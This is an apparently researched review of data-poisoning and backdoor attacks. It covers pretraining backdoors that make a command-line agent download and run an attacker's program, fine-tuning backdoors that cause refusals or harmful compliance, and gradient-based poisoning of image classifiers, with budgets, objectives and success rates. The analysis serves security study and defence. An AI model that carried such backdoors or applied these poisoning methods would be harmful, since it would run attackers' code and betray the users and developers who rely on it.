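These experiments may understate how many examples a real attacker would need. For every poisoned example, the researchers also included a dangerous request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals presumably help the model link the poisoned behaviour to the trigger. A victim's own data may not contain them, in which case the attacker might have to supply them too.

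Other fine-tuning attacks have reportedly worked with a similar number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* puts the minimum for another backdoor at 90, but this trade-press figure deserves less weight.

One hundred poisoned pairs would be 1% of the garden centre's 10,000. If the head gardener read 200 pairs at random, about two of them would be poisoned. The gardener would probably notice them if the answers were openly harmful, but not if the pairs were clean-label.

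### A harder behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complex behaviour that would survive the rest of training. They targeted an agent that carries out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could only add text to the pretraining data, and knew nothing about the model or its later training.

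The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through three stages of clean training. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the most effective type of poison gave these attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

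| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After instruction training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, any of 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any of 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

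Hu and colleagues' headline success rate is 92.7%, but they ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one run. They argue that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a reasonable measure of danger, but it can make a weak backdoor look strong. An agent that misbehaved on 2% of attempts, independently each time, would do so at least once in 32 attempts about 48% of the time. The chance of misbehaviour on any one attempt, 50.9%, is the better figure for comparing the potency of poison sets.

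Together, the two figures also show that some kinds of request set off the backdoor much more readily than others. About 7% of requests failed 32 times in a row, but practically none would have if every request had a 50.9% chance of success on each attempt.

### What clean training removed

Clean instruction training, which uses example requests with good answers, raised the file-path backdoor's success rate from 30.2% to 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so it could not reliably show the behaviour it had learned from the poison. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, changed little. Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks modestly reduced some of the other backdoors. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the file-path success rate over 32 attempts fell from 56.0% to 51.9%.

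Ordinary tests would not have exposed the poisoning. On a standard set of clean command-line requests, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command after the clean training stages, and they performed about as well as unpoisoned ones.

Clean training was more effective in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments. When they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. These experiments involved different behaviours, stages of poisoning and kinds of clean training, so they don't support a general rule about how long backdoors last, but they make it unwise to rely on later training as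 a defence.

### Why 250 documents were not enough

The command backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish one. A budget of 0.1% was about half a million short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the backdoor never worked, even with 32 attempts per request. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests, and on 0.07% of single attempts.

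Document counts exaggerate the difference between the two studies, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens each, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. Their 2,500 documents contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish, yet their attack hardly worked. This may be because the behaviour was harder to instil, because of the later training on clean data, or both.

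It is also unclear whether a constant number of documents is enough for the harder behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The larger models were also trained on more clean text. These were single runs, and results can vary widely by chance. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger and the same share of poison gave success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. An experimenter who trained one model on a selected poison set and another on a random one could easily mistake such variation for a benefit of selection.

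The form of the poison made an even larger difference. Hu and colleagues compared documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations with documents that described it in ordinary prose. At the same 0.1% budget, attacks on the largest model using the file-path trigger succeeded 3.2% of the time with demonstrations and 92.7% with descriptions. The researchers got this improvement by thinking about what a model learns from each kind of text, without ranking any examples. An attribution method that beats only a badly designed poison set may therefore offer little to a competent attacker. A fair test would compare the poison sets it produces with the best ones people can design without it.

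### Demonstrations and real attacks

In all the experiments above, researchers poisoned models they had trained themselves. Getting poison into someone else's data is a separate problem. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. They say attackers might also poison fine-tuning data by infiltrating the contractors who supply it, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less well.

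Security teams increasingly treat data poisoning as a supply-chain risk, in which an attacker compromises something the victim gets from someone else. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints can both lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. Attribution matters mainly for the datasets, because an attacker who supplies a finished checkpoint had no need to limit the number of poisoned examples. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a plausible route, in which the attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. As a defence, Help Net Security recommends asking suppliers how they control their training data. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions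 before they run than to try to guarantee clean data.

News reports also use "poisoning" for several other things. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework software, which stole login credentials. The attack targeted people who build AI agents, but it used malicious code and involved no training data. Microsoft also warns of "memory poisoning", in which an outsider inserts instructions or false facts into an assistant's stored memory, without any training. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a researcher who poisoned a downloadable model in about an hour for under $100, which is evidence about cost but not about how often criminals do it.

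Public reports are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, observes that victims are reluctant to admit that someone has compromised their systems and attackers have no reason to advertise. The victim of a backdoor may also never notice it.

### Who would gain from better selection

If an attribution tool cut the poison needed for a simple backdoor from 250 documents to 100, someone who can post freely on the web would gain little, because the other 150 documents take almost no effort to produce. A reduction would matter more for a behaviour like the malicious command, which took hundreds of thousands of documents. But an outsider who plants text for pretraining knows little about the model and would have to rely on attribution scores from a proxy model.

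In fine-tuning, an attacker can sometimes add only a few examples. A crowd worker might write only ten of the garden centre's pairs, and a dataset of fifty examples cannot contain a hundred poisoned ones. Muhamed and colleagues found that poison sets of equal size can differ widely in potency, which matters most for this kind of attacker.

An attacker who uploads a whole dataset to a fine-tuning service can include as many poisoned examples as they like, but the provider may inspect the data and reject openly harmful answers. They therefore need examples that look innocent, so a tool that could find the most effective clean-label poison would still help them.

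## What did gradient-based poisoning achieve on image classifiers?

Researchers first learned to optimise poison on image classifiers, which give each picture a label such as "dog" or "fish". A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, so a program can change each number slightly and estimate the effect on a model trained on the picture. Most of these attacks adjust the poisoned images instead of selecting which images to plant, but they use the same gradients as attribution tools.

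### A problem inside a problem

The attacker chooses the data, the victim trains on it, and only then does anyone know whether the attack worked. Finding the best poison set therefore means solving one problem nested inside another, which researchers call bilevel optimisation:

$$\min_{\Delta} \ \ell\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta^*(\Delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\Delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

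Here $x_t$ is the target image, such as a photo of a particular parrot, and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label the attacker wants the model to give it, such as "dog". The attacker changes training image $i$ by $\Delta_i$, which is zero for the clean images. The attacker chooses these changes in the outer problem, on the left, and the victim trains the model as usual in the inner problem, on the right.

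Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew* that an attacker who could add anything could simply insert the parrot photo with the label "dog". Optimisation becomes necessary when the poison has to be clean-label, so it mainly helps the attacker disguise the poison. Researchers usually enforce the clean-label condition by limiting how much each pixel may change, so that a poisoned dog photo still looks like a dog.

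The direct way to improve a poison set is to differentiate through the victim's whole training run, but for a long time this took too much computation for deep networks. Koh and Liang mention that researchers used gradients in 2012 to attack support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, but had to alter the training images visibly. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) describe a 2017 attempt to differentiate through training, which worked on simple models but failed on deep networks. The researchers behind that attempt concluded that neural networks resisted poisoning better than other methods.

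### Influence functions and a photo of a dog

Koh and Liang avoided the inner problem by estimating its result with an influence score. They differentiated that score with respect to the pixels of the training image:

$$\nabla_x \, \text{score}(z, q) = \nabla_\theta \ell(q; \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \theta)$$

The query $q$ is a test photo with its correct label, so the attacker changes the pixels of training image $z$ to lower the score. The formula is accurate only for small changes, so Koh and Liang retrained the model and recomputed the gradient after each small step.

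One attack targeted a network trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. The network had labelled 591 of 600 test photos correctly. The attack targeted each of those 591 photos separately, making invisible changes to training images so that the network would get the photo wrong. Changing one training image was enough for 57% of the photos, changing two was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one.

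These numbers come from favourable conditions. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of the network, which amounts to fitting a simple classifier to fixed features, the case where influence functions work best. They also expected the attack to get harder with more training data. The changes to the images were invisible, and so small that saving the images in an ordinary format, which stores colour as 8-bit numbers, would have erased them.

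Koh and Liang altered a single training image to raise the network's average loss on 30 photos of Koh's dog, which made the network misclassify 16 of them. The altered image showed both a dog and a fish, and the network was less confident about it than about any other training image. Ambiguous images have high loss, which gives them more influence, so ranking images by influence could help an attacker find good ones to alter.

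### Looking two steps ahead

The next popular method, feature collision, avoided the nested problem in another way. The attacker adjusts a training image until the network's internal features for it nearly match those of the target. If a victim then fine-tunes the network on this image, the network will tend to give the target the image's label. But this works only if the features barely change during training. When Huang and colleagues tried it on networks trained from scratch, it did not succeed at any poison budget.

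MetaPoison approximates the inner problem by carrying out a small part of it. Starting from a partly trained network with parameters $\theta_0$, the program takes two training steps on data $X$ that includes the poisoned images:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0; X), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_1; X)$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. It then checks the loss on the parrot with the label "dog" at $\theta_2$. Both steps depend on the poisoned pixels, so the program can differentiate back through them and find which pixel changes would have made that loss lower.

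Huang and colleagues simulated only two steps of a training run that takes thousands. They argue that the first steps capture most of the useful gradient, while numerical errors build up over longer stretches. Another reason is that the attacker doesn't know the victim's starting parameters or the order of the data. Poison designed on one network was too specific to that network at that stage of training, and failed to steer new ones. They therefore averaged over many networks at different stages of training and regularly replaced the oldest with fresh ones.

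The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. When 500 training images (1%) were altered, 40% to 90% of newly trained networks gave the target photo the attacker's label, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes. Altering fewer images made the attack less successful, with most of the decline between 1% and 0.1%, although a single altered dog photo was occasionally enough for it to succeed. Overall accuracy hardly changed unless at least 10% of the images were altered.

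Poisoning a model during fine-tuning took far less poison than poisoning one trained from scratch. When the victim started from the same pretrained network that the attackers had used to design the poison, about 25 altered images out of 50,000 gave a 100% success rate. The fine-tuning and from-scratch tests used different networks, so the budgets are only roughly comparable. Of these experiments, the fine-tuning test is closest to the garden centre's case, because anyone can download the model the garden centre starts from.

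### Matching the target's gradient

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues drop the look-ahead steps as well. If the parrot were in the training set with the label "dog", its gradient would push the network towards the wrong answer. The constraint rules out that example, but the attacker can adjust real dog photos until their combined gradient points the same way. Researchers also use this technique, called gradient matching, to compress datasets.

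Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images with their own, correct labels. The program adjusts the pixels, within the permitted limits, to minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

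Suppose a network has only two parameters and the target gradient is (3, 4). Before any adjustment, the poisoned images have a combined gradient of (4, −3). The dot product of the two gradients is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so training on these images doesn't affect the target. After adjustment, the combined gradient is (4, 3) and the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.04. If the victim takes a training step of size 0.01 on the poisoned images, the loss on the parrot labelled "dog" falls by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, which makes the network more likely to classify the parrot as a dog even though the victim never sees it with that label.

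The numerator is the product that TracIn uses to score training examples. Gradient matching changes the data to increase this product, after correcting for the gradients' lengths. The objective evaluates the poison images together. Two images with gradients (7, −1) and (1, 7) have cosine similarities of 0.48 and 0.88 with the target, but their sum, (8, 6), reaches 0.96. A tool that scored images one at a time would undervalue the first image.

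### Where the argument is only local

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient stays well within 90 degrees of the target gradient from some point on, and the steps are small enough, then each step lowers the attacker's loss. Training eventually reaches a point where that loss has no slope, but the loss may still be high there, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will give the target image the label the attacker wants.

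The larger gap is between what the theorem assumes and what the attacker controls. The attacker aligns the gradients at a single setting of the parameters, taken from a network trained on clean data. The victim's parameters start elsewhere and change throughout training, which changes both gradients. The victim also trains mostly on clean images. Suppose the clean images in a batch contribute a gradient of (−9, −1) in the two-parameter example. Adding the poison's (4, 3) gives (−5, 2), whose product with (3, 4) is −7. The step therefore makes the label "dog" less likely for the parrot, though by a smaller amount than without the poison, when the product would be −31.

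Whether alignment lasts therefore has to be measured. Geiping and colleagues tracked it while training a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. The average cosine similarity between the target gradient and each batch's gradient stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but on clean data it turned negative after the first phase. This explains why the attack worked in that run, but it doesn't show which other networks or targets alignment will carry over to.

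### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues picked ten random targets on CIFAR-10 and, for each, trained eight new networks on data with 1% poison. They compared their objective with those of two feature-based attacks, using the same procedure for all three, and with the full MetaPoison method:

| Victim network | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye polytope | Feature collision |
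|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 86% | 35% | 79% | 53% |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 43% | 4% | 1% |

The bullseye method surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space. Like feature collision, it did reasonably well on the shallow network but hardly ever worked on the deeper one. The budget was the same in every column, so the differences come from how the attackers designed the poison.

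Gradient matching also made it practical to poison larger datasets such as ImageNet, which has more than a million photos in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues reported that MetaPoison's computation on CIFAR-10 was equivalent to nearly 9,000 passes through the training data, and estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Their method took less than four hours because it needs only the poisoned images and one trained network. They could use a public network as the proxy model, without training an ImageNet classifier themselves.

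The attack altered 0.05% of ImageNet and changed no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. It succeeded on eight of ten newly trained ResNet-18 networks (80%), each with a different target.

Both groups also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained image classifiers on customers' data without revealing how. MetaPoison succeeded over 15% of the time with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 altered. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet for a single target and allowed larger pixel changes. The classifier ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

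### Do these attacks survive ordinary training?

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, June 2020), which appeared between the first versions of *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew*, argued that the field's success rates depended on unrealistic tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated the original experiments for four earlier attacks, not including MetaPoison, as closely as possible and got success rates of 69% to 92%. They then changed one condition at a time.

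Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used a more common optimiser and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, as most developers do. The success rate of a related attack, convex polytope, fell from 88% to 19%. Three of the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time if the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's. Feature collision also worked only 7% of the time when the researchers mirrored the target photo, which is a problem for an attacker who wants a physical object misclassified from any angle. Some supposedly clean-label images were visibly distorted.

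Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned the practice of measuring the poison budget as a percentage of the training data. When they poisoned 1% of the data, success rates rose or fell with dataset size in no consistent pattern. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, which is another reason to distrust percentages.

They then built a common benchmark with random targets and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. A later version included gradient matching. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison:

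| Attack | Fine-tuning, network known to attacker | Fine-tuning, other networks | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The bullseye attack dropped from 85% to 8.5% when the attacker used the wrong proxy. In these fine-tuning tests the victim trained only the last layer, so the attack's success depended on whether the attacker had the right features.

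The newer attacks are more robust to changes in the victim's training settings and network design, partly because their designers planned for variation. Huang and colleagues found that large changes in training settings, including random cropping and flipping, weakened MetaPoison only moderately. Poison crafted on one network design also worked on others, with success rates above 70% for the best proxy network. Gradient matching was more fragile at first, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 33% when the victim cropped and flipped the images. It recovered to 91% once Geiping and colleagues simulated those changes while designing the poison.

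They also ran the benchmark themselves. Using a ResNet-18 as the proxy, they succeeded on 45% of ResNet-18 victims, 36% of victims with a similar design and 8% of victims with a very different one. Designing the poison on all three types of model at once raised the 8% to 35%.

This partly answers the objection, because an attacker who can guess a few likely designs doesn't need to know the exact one. But 45% is half the 90% that the same method reached on the same type of network in its original tests, which allowed pixel changes twice as large.

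### Making a classifier worse at everything

The attacks so far aim at one photo or one trigger. Lowering accuracy on all photos is harder, because the clean data keeps teaching the right answers. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed Gradient Cancelling, which works backwards from a bad model. The attacker first corrupts a trained network's parameters directly until it performs badly. They then craft poison that makes those parameters a resting point for training, where the gradients of the clean and poisoned data add up to zero:

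$$g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon \, g_{\text{poison}} = 0$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are average gradients at the bad parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned images per clean one. To cancel the clean gradient, the poisoned images need a gradient of the right size as well as the right direction, whereas gradient matching needs only the right direction. If the clean gradient is (2, −1) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, the poisoned images need an average gradient of about (−67, 33), which is more than thirty times as large. Lu and colleagues prove that for many classifiers, an attacker cannot reach some bad parameters with less than a certain share of poison, however the poison is designed.

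Even with only partial cancelling, adding 3% poison to CIFAR-10 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, from about 95%. Gradient matching, adapted to the same goal, lowered it by 6.0 points.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies a much more powerful attacker, who sees the victim's parameters at every training step and makes new poison each time. An outsider who uploads a dataset once has no such access. With 1% poison, the attack left the network no better than random guessing in three of four training runs. When the network was trained with the Adam optimiser, the same amount of poison lowered its best accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%.

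In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues returned to an attacker who makes the poison once, and solved the nested problem almost directly. They trained a network on the poisoned data, used a metagradient to find how each poisoned pixel affected the final loss, and adjusted the images and labels. They repeated this process with new starting parameters and a new order of images each time, so the poison could not depend on one particular run.

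The attack altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) and lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network achieves on clean data. Under the same constraint, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

That last figure is far below the 13.7 points that Lu and colleagues reported. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poisoned image be a valid picture. Without it, pixels can be brighter than white or darker than black, and these extreme values help produce the very large gradients that cancelling needs. Lu and colleagues' own tests on handwritten digits support this explanation. When they restricted pixels to the normal range, the damage from 3% poison fell from 22.8 points to 11.3 for a simple classifier, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for a small network. But the pixel range may not be the whole reason,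 because those reductions are about half or less, while the gap on CIFAR-10 is more than tenfold. The two teams also used different networks and training procedures, and one added poisoned images while the other replaced clean ones.

The metagradient attack also had favourable conditions. The attackers knew the clean data and used the smoothed training routine that metagradients need. Unlike clean-label attackers, they did not have to keep the images looking natural or the labels correct. When they reused the poison on a standard training routine, accuracy still fell by 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the attack does not depend entirely on the smoothing.

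### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

All these attacks require data that can be changed by small amounts. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can change each of them a little without changing what the picture shows. The gradient gives the best direction for every number at once, and thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the network.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can. An attacker who wanted to adjust the word "balcony" could only replace it with another word, such as "terrace" or "roof". Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so a program can compute a gradient for that list. But following the gradient leads to numbers that don't match any word, and the nearest real word may have quite a different effect. Each swap is also visible and may change the meaning or break the grammar.

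Influence functions can still estimate the effect of replacing one training example with another, by treating the replacement as moving weight from the old example to the new one. Koh and Liang derived this estimate in 2017 and noted that it applied to text, but did not test it. An attacker who uses it has to search through candidate edits instead of following a gradient. This difficulty also applies to Infusion, a more recent method that uses influence functions to edit training documents.

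An attacker can also keep the wording unchanged and pick the most effective examples from a large pool, which is what attribution rankings are designed for. The image experiments provide little evidence about this kind of selection. Huang and colleagues altered the first images in a class, Geiping and colleagues chose images at random, and Engstrom and colleagues fixed their choice of images in advance for simplicity.

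## Do attribution rankings pick stronger poison sets for language models?

The best attribution rankings pick stronger poison sets than a single random draw, but the advantage is unreliable, and an attacker who can test many random sets does about as well. The main evidence comes from Muhamed and colleagues, who compared attribution rankings with random choice and with a predictor that evaluates whole sets.

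### Earlier attempts to choose poison

Separate research on images had already studied how to select poison. In a simple backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them a false label. Attackers usually picked those images at random. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a network never forgets roughly two-thirds of the poisoned images once it has learned them, but forgets the rest at least once and has to learn them again. The forgettable images contributed more to the backdoor. By running practice attacks and keeping these images, the researchers matched the success rate of random selection with 47% to 75% as much poison.

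In the same experiments, selection raised the success rate at a fixed budget by only about two to five percentage points, because random selection already succeeded more than 90% of the time at most of the budgets tested. The reduction in poison also depended on how closely the practice attacks resembled the victim's training. When the victim used other networks or training settings, selection reduced the amount of poison needed by 9% to 59%. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) likewise found that selection works less well when the attacker's practice attacks differ from the victim's training.

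In early work on language models, Wan, Wallace and colleagues optimised their poison with a very crude proxy that treats a text as an unordered collection of words (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023). They needed as few as 100 examples.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked preference training by swapping the better and worse answers in some pairs and adding a trigger. They ranked the pairs by how strongly a full language model trained on clean data favoured the better answer, and poisoned the highest-ranked ones. Poisoning 0.5% of the data this way, about 212 pairs, reportedly did as much harm as poisoning 4% to 5% at random.

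The size of that saving depends on the measure. After the model had trained for five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. The other measure, a reward model's score, was 2.46 with 0.5% selected poison, 3.02 with 4% random poison and 4.26 with 5% random poison. At 0.1%, or about 43 pairs, selected poison did no better than random poison on either measure.

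Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried ranking examples by their gradients, which beat random choice but did worse than the simpler score. This is weak evidence against attribution, because they compared each example's gradient with the dataset's average gradient rather than with the gradient of the behaviour the attacker wanted.

### Rankings against luck

Muhamed and colleagues made that second comparison. They planted three backdoors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which made the model refuse harmless requests, answer with a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests. In the smaller version of the experiment, the attacker had a pool of 800 or 900 candidates and could add only two to five of them to 100 or 200 clean examples. A pool of 900 contains about 27 billion sets of four. The only sure way to measure a set's potency is to run a trial by fine-tuning the model on the set and testing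 the result.

For the refusal backdoor, 82% of random sets had a success rate of zero and the average was 4%, but the best of 1,500 reached 39%. A defender who tried a few random sets would probably conclude that four poisoned examples are harmless.

The researchers tested between 14 and 19 attribution scores and related measures on each backdoor. For most of them, they added up the scores of the examples in each set, ran trials on the ten highest-scoring sets and kept the best. The table gives success rates for the main methods, including one that combines TRAK with the similarity of internal activations:

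| How the attacker chose the set | Trials | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random set, on average | none | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Gradient direction | 10 | 25% | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| Gradient direction and size | 10 | 19% | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| Influence functions | 10 | 38% | 52% | 0% | 30% |
| TRAK | 10 | 37% | 57% | 0% | 31% |
| TRAK with activations | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
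| TRAK with activations | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned predictor | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The best attribution method averaged 40%, against 24% for a random set. That comparison favors attribution, which had ten attempts, while the random figure is for a single draw. A larger version of the experiment, with five or nine poisoned examples and about a thousand clean ones, used ten attempts for both. The best of ten random sets averaged 34%. One attribution method did better, at 38%, and the other eight did worse.

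Attribution and random search tied at 56% with 1,500 trials each. Attribution did much better than random search on the refusal backdoor but worse on the other two.

The learned predictor is trained on the results of earlier trials and estimates a whole set's potency from the text of its examples. It averaged 77%, 21 points more than either alternative with the same number of trials. Muhamed and colleagues report a lead of 30 points over attribution in their abstract. This matches a comparison with the best ten-trial method chosen separately for each backdoor (42%, 58% and 41%, an average of 47%), but an attacker would not know in advance which method to use for which backdoor. The lead over the best single ten-trial method in the table is 37 points.

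Attribution seems most useful to an attacker who can run very few trials. On SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, TRAK reached 36% with ten trials. Random search passed 36% before 100 trials but levelled off at about 45%. TRAK reached 54% with 1,500 trials, and the learned predictor needed about 370 to reach 68%.

### Errors in the individual scores

A ranking can fail because the scores are wrong, or because scores that are correct for single examples don't add up to the effect of the whole set. To separate these causes, Muhamed and colleagues tested each candidate on its own and compared the measured effects with TRAK's scores. Their training procedure gave the same result every time, so chance differences between runs can't explain why the effects and scores disagreed.

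| Backdoor | Rank correlation | Top 100 in both rankings | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.52 | 25 | 11 |
| Command | 0.23 | 19 | 11 |
| Compliance | −0.17 | 3 | 12 or 13 |

TRAK never identified the most effective single example. Its scores were moderately informative for the refusal backdoor but slightly misleading for the compliance backdoor, where the sets it chose also failed completely. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that TRAK misses what happens over many passes through the data, because it uses gradients from one fixed version of the model.

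A related problem appears in tests without poison. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to check that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then computed influence scores for queries that depended on the pattern or fact. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the pattern or fact. Some of these may still have helped the model indirectly, so they are not necessarily mistakes. But a ranking that mixes direct and indirect evidence is a poor guide for someone who can plant only four examples.

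### Redundant and complementary examples

Even perfect individual scores can pick a weak set. Muhamed and colleagues write the potency of a set $S$ as a sum of separate effects and interactions:

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i<j}} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $a_i$ is the separate effect of example $i$, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect, positive or negative, of including examples $i$ and $j$ together. Two examples are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative and complementary if it is positive. A ranking uses only the $a_i$.

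Suppose the garden prankster can plant two pairs and has three to choose from. Alone, pair A would add 20 points to the success rate, B would add 18 and C would add 12. A and B contain almost the same question, so planting both adds 16 points less than the sum of their separate effects. A and C cover different situations, and planting both adds 8 points more than the sum. A and B rank highest, and planting them adds 20 + 18 − 16 = 22 points. Planting A and C would add 20 + 12 + 8 = 40.

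For the refusal backdoor, Muhamed and colleagues built a set of four examples by testing every possible addition at each step, and it reached 76% success. The four examples with the best individual effects reached 49%. Those effects were measured in trials rather than estimated, so the 27-point difference is due to interactions between examples. Four copies of the best single example had no success.

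The researchers also point to a sharp threshold as evidence of interactions between examples. The step-by-step set for the refusal backdoor had no success with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between two sets of four, because a threshold could appear even if each example affected the model equally and independently, and the behaviour emerged only once the total effect was large enough.

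Theoretical work explains why there is no simple fix. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) notes that methods that add up influence scores aren't guaranteed to find the best group. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes cases where the best set of a given size leaves out an example that looked best earlier, so a method that only adds examples can't reach it. Still, adding one example at a time worked well for Muhamed and colleagues when they measured each step with trials. It averaged 78% across the three backdoors, but took thousands of trials for two of them.

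These findings seem to conflict with an earlier result from Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019). In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, they found that the summed influence of a group correlated surprisingly well with its real effect on many datasets, even where the estimated size of the effect was badly wrong. They added that this need not hold in general. A good correlation across many kinds of group is also weak evidence about the few sets at the very top of a ranking, where redundancy is probably worst.

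The same thing happens when developers choose useful data. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that standard influence-based selection of instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random selection. They got the best results on five of seven tasks by adding a term that lowers an example's score if its effect overlaps with the effects of examples already chosen. For classifiers, they also showed that similar examples tend to be redundant when they share a label and complementary when they don't.

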